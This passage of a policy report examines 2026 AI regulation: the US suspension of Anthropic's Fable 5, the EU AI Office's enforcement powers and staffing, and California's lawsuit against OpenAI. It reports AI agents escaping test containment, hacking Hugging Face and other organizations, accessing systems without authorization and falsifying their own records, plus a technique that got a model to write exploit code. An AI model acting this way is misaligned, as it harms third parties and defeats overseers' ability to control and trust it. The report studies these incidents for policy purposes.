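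Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that evening that the order did not specify the danger. The company worked out that the cause was the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Every model the company tried, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but it also tried other companies' models, so outsiders could repeat the comparison.

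Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It works in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If that's right, the classifier did very little to make the public safer.

On June 26 the U.S. government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed an export license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1.

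Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI and the bureau that issued the order both belong to the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another had treated as a threat to national security.

The government got a classifier out of the dispute, along with promises from Anthropic of earlier access for government testers, quick warnings when it learns of serious ways around its safeguards, staff and computing for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Some of this extended what Anthropic already did. A testing institute could have asked for all of it, but Anthropic could have refused.

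### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models while Fable was still offline. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release them to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to making such government control over access the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

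The delay was therefore about 12 days. The government never issued an order, and didn't need to, because it had shut down a rival's best model two weeks earlier.

### Licensing without a statute

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues against this arrangement. He says the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models by setting standards, deciding who may use a model early, and deciding when it can go on sale, though Congress has not passed a law telling it to. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, and he thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate in itself. He worries that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

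This criticism comes from a left-leaning think tank attacking a Republican president, but critics elsewhere agree with much of it. A June 26 post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto and involuntary system of approval, as its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks PYMNTS repeated, and blamed the government's failure to hire experts in advance.

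The administration answers that the framework is voluntary. It points to the clause disclaiming any license, and says that it works "hand-in-hand with American industry" while its predecessor gave instructions from above. It justified the action on Fable by citing the danger that hostile users could get around the safeguards, and Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests. A defender could add that export controls are an established legal power, which the government used once against a specific risk and dropped when the company dealt with that risk.

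That defense fits the written framework better than it fits what happened in June. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. But the government never openly tried to create one. It restricted Fable under export laws and got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 by asking, which left the company nothing to challenge in court. Developers that saw both events will probably treat the next request as an instruction.

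### Speed and its price

The government acted three days after the release, faster than any fine or lawsuit could have worked, and that speed is the strongest point in its favor. If Fable had been able to help criminals attack hospitals or power stations, even a month's delay might have been disastrous. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, though through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

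The government's speed made its action less accurate. Anthropic had submitted Fable to months of work on safeguards and to testing by two governments, and it still lost its best product over an ability that it says much weaker models shared. Punishing a company that ran the tests gives developers less reason to run them. Developers also can't follow a standard they have never seen. The surest lesson of June may have been to stay on good terms with the White House, which Anthropic had not done. Because the company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the government wanted to hurt a company it disliked. There is no proof of that motive, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss when the government publishes neither its criteria nor its evidence.

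An appeal would have been difficult too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for controls of this kind, exempts decisions made under it from most of the rules that let companies challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could have raised a constitutional claim, but the case would probably have outlasted the ban. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observed that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Negotiation was the sensible choice, so no judge examined the government's evidence.

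Congress could correct these faults and keep most of the speed. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review. A law might let the government suspend a release immediately, but require it to give the developer its technical reasons within two or three days and end the suspension after two weeks unless a judge extended it. CAISI could supply those reasons, but it would have to repeat a test like Amazon's on the suspect model and its rivals within those few days. That would require staff on standby, computing that doesn't come from the developer, and much more than $11 million a year.

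## The European AI Office and its enforcement powers

The United States has no equivalent of the European Union's AI Act. Adopted in 2024, the act lets officials demand a developer's documents, test its models and order a dangerous one off the market. Developers can challenge these decisions in court. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities police most AI systems, while only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission does this through its AI Office.

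Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

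### From a question to a fine

According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office said in a published FAQ that its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, the Act provides formal powers of increasing severity, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out article by article.

Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and information, such as a developer's technical documentation and its reports on a model. If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the developer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

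Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if its scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk. It can require access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute has to negotiate for similar access. But Articles 91 and 92 don't provide for compulsory staff interviews or the surprise inspections that the Commission uses in competition cases. Officials could test a model themselves, but they would rely mainly on documents supplied by the company to learn how it makes decisions.

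Under Article 93, if the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, to add safeguards or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

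Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applies the 3% maximum to developers that ignore information requests or refuse access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Under the lower maximum, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €600 million for a serious breach but only €200 million for hiding the evidence of it, which would give it an incentive to obstruct investigators.

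If that developer could save €50 million by skipping a round of safety tests, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined were above about 8%. But regulators rarely start at the maximum. With a fine of €60 million, the chance would have to be above about 83%, which no regulator can guarantee.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can help national authorities on request. The Commission selects the members for their knowledge of AI. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who criticized the use of flawed AI tools in METR's investigation at OpenAI, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

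The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under Article 90, it can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk and so should face the stricter duties. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of national representatives. It doesn't have to act, even if the panel is convinced of a danger.

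Suppose several panel members notice that a new model is much better at hacking than its developer has claimed. They describe their tests in an alert, and the Office asks the developer for its own results. If the answer is evasive, the Office can demand access to the model and appoint some of the same experts to test it. Panel members can also ask the Commission to request information they need, so they don't have to rely on what is public.

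This arrangement gives the Office expertise it could not easily hire, but outside experts are most likely to notice problems in models they can use. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, so no panel member could have tested it beforehand.

The panel is also new. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In October its experts discussed the summer's incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They told her that leading labs were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Such a discussion may influence a commissioner,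 but it doesn't have the legal effect of an alert.

### Seventy people

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Many of them do work other than enforcement, such as promoting European AI. The teams that matter most for frontier developers are regulation and compliance, with 34 staff, and AI safety, with 38. Most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

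| When | Staff closest to the AI Act's enforcement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 30 | Count by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament |
| July 2026 | 72 | The two teams together |
| 2027, if the EU approves the money | About 110 | 38 more posts proposed by the Commission |
| 2030, as recommended | At least 160 | Pour Demain, a think tank |

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, thought the Office needed more than 200 people implementing the Act within a year. The number of staff doing this work has more than doubled since then but is still barely a third of 200.

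Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement it would have to do. Even with all 38 new posts, the two teams would be about 50 people short of the staffing Pour Demain recommends. The true gap is probably wider, because that recommendation covers the supervision of general-purpose models and the teams have other duties. The compliance team deals with AI regulation in general. An amendment to the Act this summer also made the Office responsible for AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and for those inside very large online platforms.

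Whether 160 would be enough depends on what the Office wants to do. In August it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright alone, nearly one for each member of the compliance team. A team of that size can read 30 sets of documents, but an examination of one frontier developer as deep as an AAL-2 audit could occupy several specialists for months. The Office could probably manage examinations that deep for one or two developers at a time.

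Pay is only part of the Office's difficulty in hiring. Transformer found job postings in 2025 that offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low taxes. This is good pay in most of Europe, but it is well below the British institute's top rate and even further below what AI companies offer. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities across 27 countries. Hiring takes months, and some candidates find other jobs while they wait. At least two of the Office's staff left for the British institute in 2025.

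The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slow recruitment can be. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The new posts for 2027 are contract positions, which may not appeal to someone with a permanent job at an AI company.

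The Office can contract for some of the expertise it can't hire. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Brundage estimates that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so €9 million would pay for about ten at most, and the money also has to cover designing tests. Few qualified evaluators are available at any price, and those who rely on invitations from developers may be reluctant to write a report that gets a developer fined.

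### The fee for online platforms

The Commission already charges some technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it estimates the cost of supervising very large platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It divides this cost among them, mainly by number of users. Article 43 limits each company's share to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. The first round of fees totalled about €45 million.

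That is close to the €46.5 million that the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, gave as the AI Office's funding. But the money from platforms pays for enforcing the Digital Services Act, and the AI Act has no equivalent charge on developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office therefore depends on the EU's general budget, and its 38 proposed posts have to wait for the 2027 budget procedure.

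Copying the platform fee exactly would be a mistake, because it is capped at a share of profit. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much work it creates for the regulator. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with a disproportionate part of the bill. The problem would be worse for AI, since a frontier developer can have billions in sales and still spend more than it earns. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion and no profit would owe nothing under the present cap. If the cap were 0.05% of turnover instead, that developer would owe up to €10 million, and five developers of that size could cover the AI Office's whole budget.

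In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to establish how it calculated them. The court accepted most of the substance and left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure. Legislators who want an AI fee could avoid this problem by putting the formula in the law itself.

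### The first requests

The Office used its new powers within three weeks. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their stricter duties.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some of the developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. She asked how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. She also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored models after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that she later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models ran in environments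 they could not break out of. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Several of these questions cover topics that METR's investigators had agreed to leave out. The Office can fine a developer for false or incomplete answers, but a developer that refuses a question from METR risks only some bad publicity.

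In October the inquiry became more specific. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. The cases were the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and requested more. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU.

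Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal case or found that either company broke the law.

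### Does the Act cover a test?

Both companies' agents escaped during internal testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers these incidents, the Commission has no legal case against the developers, no matter how careless they were.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", Bot Mutiny reports. The Act is product legislation, and most of its duties apply only when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. He added, probably correctly, that legislators never imagined this problem.

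According to an official who spoke anonymously, the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The attack affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Article 2 offers some support for the Commission's position, because its exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data on how a system performs. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in isolation, so the definition fits an escape poorly.

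A second argument is that poor containment during a test is itself a failure to manage risk, wherever the agents went. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the planned investigations gave Bloomberg a similar explanation. The argument would be strongest for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, since nobody could then say that it was only ever a research project.

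This is complicated in the Hugging Face case because most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. The Commission could argue that a research model that helps to build and test OpenAI's next product is essential to that product. The Commission would have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, if OpenAI was offering that model in Europe at the time of the attack.

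OpenAI's own conduct can also be used against it. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, which suggests OpenAI thought the Act might apply. But the company may only have been cautious, and the notification doesn't bind a court. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This breach could be easier to prove, because the Commission would mainly have to show that a report was due and that OpenAI never submitted it. OpenAI could respond that it didn't have to report an incident that arose from a test.

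OpenAI could also base a defense on timing. The attack happened in July, and the Commission's power to fine began on August 2. OpenAI's duties were already in force in July, but a court might not let the Commission punish conduct from before August 2. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the failures continued after that date.

The exemption is reasonable, because a university or a startup should not need a regulator's approval for every experiment. But under the Commission's narrower argument, if two developers contained their agents equally badly, only the one whose agents happened to reach a company with European customers would face a penalty. Checking containment before an escape would make more sense, and that requires the broader reading of the duty to manage risk. Until a court rules on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models, the Office will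 have to assume that it could lose. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the question.

The AI Office's strongest remedy, ordering a model off the market, would also be of little use against OpenAI's research model, which was never on the market and had already been shut down by OpenAI. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out that a developer can always say it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

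### Dialogue or early enforcement

A Commission official told Soares that the Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There is a reasonable case for this. The Office has far fewer experts than the companies it supervises, and engineers who trust it will explain things that lawyers would leave out of a letter. Nobody has settled what good containment looks like, so a fine now might punish a company for failing to meet a standard that did not exist. A developer that feels harassed could also delay releasing its models in Europe.

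Political pressure could also deter the Office from fining frontier developers, almost all of which are American. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

In its dialogue with developers, the AI Office can also draw on the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send them fewer requests than it sends to companies that have not signed, such as Meta. This saves staff time, but OpenAI's missing report suggests that a signature is weak evidence of compliance.

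SaferAI, a nonprofit, wants the Office to act early. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, so she thought they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with areas such as hacking, without neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

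The AI Office would deter frontier developers more if it concentrated its investigations on them. If it could carry out four serious investigations a year and chose at random among 30 companies, each company would have about a 13% chance of being investigated that year. Choosing only among five frontier developers would raise that chance to 80% for each of them. The other 25 companies would face little risk of investigation for a while, but their models are less likely to cause a disaster.

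The Digital Services Act offers a useful precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and then against TikTok, Meta and others. It fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. However, that enforcement team was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law. Enforcement was also slow. The case against X began in December 2023 and led to its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At the same pace, a case opened against OpenAI this winter would end around the start of 2029, when the models would be long obsolete.

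SaferAI seems right about where to concentrate. The Office has already tried the alternative, spending a year in dialogue before August, and still found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. But the Commission could enforce early without imposing an early fine, by opening a formal case and offering to settle it for binding commitments. OpenAI could commit, for example, to keep logs its agents can't alter, report every escape within a few days and let outside experts test its containment twice a year. A settlement might take months instead of years. If OpenAI then broke a commitment, the Commission could probably act on the breach without first winning the argument about the research exemption.

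## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the state transparency laws

On November 16, 2026, while the European Commission was still weighing OpenAI's answers, California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit concerns the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. California's law for frontier developers, SB 53, had been in effect since January, but Bonta relied instead on a general consumer protection statute and the much older law of public nuisance.

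### Deception and nuisance

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while stripping safeguards from those models and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No judge has ruled on these allegations yet.

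The first legal ground is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state needs to prove only one of the three. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in ordinary fraud cases, because Bonta has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on them or lost money, or that OpenAI meant to mislead.

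Bonta's strongest evidence is probably OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous models. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for. A specific promise like that is easier to prove false than a vague assurance about taking safety seriously, because a court can compare it with the company's records.

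To show that a practice was unfair, the state would generally have to argue that its harm outweighed any good reason for it, although California courts have not settled on a single test. An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. The state's computer crime statute is an obvious candidate, but it covers people who knowingly break into systems, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face.

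The second ground, public nuisance, covers conditions that endanger health or interfere with the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. The manufacturers' knowledge of the danger also mattered in California's best-known recent nuisance case, which was over lead paint. That may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

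The nuisance claim is riskier because OpenAI can argue that the break-in at Hugging Face, a single company, is over and did not interfere with any right of the general public. Bonta answers that the danger continues and threatens anything connected to the internet. He cites attacks on other databases and websites, and OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

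### What Bonta wants from the court

An injunction would order OpenAI to change its practices. Abatement would make the company remove the danger that constitutes the nuisance, or pay for its removal. In the lead paint case, a judge ordered three manufacturers to put $1.15 billion into a fund for cleaning up homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the suit began. Because OpenAI has no physical contamination to clean up, abatement would probably look much like the injunction, requiring logs that agents cannot alter and better isolation of tests.

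*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. This remedy deters only in combination with a penalty. If OpenAI saved $50 million by skimping on monitoring and a court took back that amount, the company would be no worse off than if it had complied, so any chance of escaping detection would make the breach profitable on average. The profits would also be hard to calculate, because the research model behind most of the attack had never gone on sale.

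The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had, since July, published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models. It also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

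OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out has some merit. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to control the models they test. But a common practice can still be a nuisance, and its being common is no defense to a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own practices. OpenAI's repairs may help it more, since a judge has less reason to order changes the company has already made.

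### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a short report with every new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Normally every three months, these larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

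The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

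The reporting duty has a similarly high threshold. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state emergency official told lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

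That answer may have been premature. SB 53 also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Two weeks after the hearing, METR's investigators reported that agents had falsified entries in their own records. OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. But the known falsifications were small experiments, and the state would have struggled to connect them to a catastrophe.

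### Why the complaint uses general law

The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, and the $2,500 penalty comes from the Unfair Competition Law. The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice under that law. The allegation that OpenAI disregarded its own framework closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with one.

SB 53's thresholds are the most likely reason Bonta avoided a direct claim under it. The law's frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that a break-in that injured nobody fell outside them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can sue over a misleading promise about monitoring even if the danger was far less than catastrophic. That law could also allow a much larger total penalty, depending on how a judge counts violations.

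No one has had much success with SB 53 so far either. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying.

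### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the penalties by 90%.

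| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Source of money | No new funding for enforcement | Charges on large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
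| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The new office is New York's best improvement on SB 53. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers at their expense, so it has experience examining companies and billing them. If the office had a budget of $5 million a year, it could employ about 11 staff at the $460,000 per person that AVERI budgets, and five developers sharing the bill equally would each pay $1 million. The office can also write rules, which might let it address new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature.

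### A million dollars against twenty billion

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 26 minutes. If skipping safety tests saved it $50 million, as in the earlier example, a single maximum penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. The state would need to prove more than 50 separate violations for the penalties to exceed the savings.

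The Unfair Competition Law's smaller penalty can add up to a larger total because a court may count very many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on advertising.

| Hypothetical penalty | Calculation | Total | Share of $20 billion revenue |
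|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.015% |
| Unfair Competition Law, counting escapes | 80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants | $400,000 | 0.002% |
| The same, counting actions in the attack | 17,600 × $2,500 × 2 defendants | $88 million | 0.44% |
| The same, counting misled users | 1 million × $2,500 × 2 defendants | $5 billion | 25% |
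| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | $600 million | 3% |

The figure of 17,600 attack steps comes from the complaint, but the million misled users are hypothetical. A judge would be unlikely to impose a penalty near $5 billion, since the law requires the court to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. Still, with a range from $400,000 to $5 billion, neither side can predict the penalty well, which will affect any settlement. The range also shows why Bonta devotes so much of the complaint to deception, since counting violations by the number of people who saw a misleading promise produces far larger sums than counting them by the number of escapes.

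SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties for the worst violations at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. If that computing cost $1 billion, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

### Eight lawyers

The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervisors and five deputies. If they all worked full-time on the case and each cost the state $300,000 a year with overheads, the team would cost $2.4 million a year, which the developer in the example would earn in just over an hour. The Attorney General's office has other lawyers, but SB 53 set aside no money for enforcement. State law reserves penalties under the Unfair Competition Law for consumer protection work, so winning this case could help pay for the next one, but the penalties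 would come too late to fund this one.

The office will also need technical experts and computing. A lawsuit over 80 escapes could require far more computing than the $400,000 worth that METR's investigators used.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, Bonta's subpoena produced less information about the July attack than three researchers received by invitation.

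Much of the detail in the complaint therefore matches what others had already published. Its counts of the agents involved come from METR's investigators and its number of escapes from OpenAI, and Hugging Face had published a count of the attackers' actions. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools, because the state can question employees under oath and ask a judge to punish OpenAI if it withholds evidence. The state can also ask questions that METR's investigators agreed not to ask, including why the tests continued after the warnings in June and July.

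Bonta may also have leverage from a binding agreement with OpenAI, something few regulators have with a company they are investigating. He helped clear the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, and in return it signed the agreement, which contains security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarized a Politico report.

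On August 3, 15 attorneys general from other states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent OpenAI a joint letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, from the model behind the attack to employees' complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could impose sanctions if it destroyed them. They did not tell OpenAI to hand the records over. They also asked the company to stop the hacking tests until it could run them safely. The attorneys general relied on public reporting and repeated the theory that the agents were trying to get an answer key, which METR's investigators later corrected.

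In October, eight states, six of which had signed that letter, filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, noted that the states shared counsel and that the complaints had long identical passages. Many of the claims resembled those the states had recently settled with Meta. Sharing lawyers lets a small state sue a company it could not afford to sue alone. It does less to uncover new evidence, because the complaints largely repeat the same facts.

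### Protection for insiders

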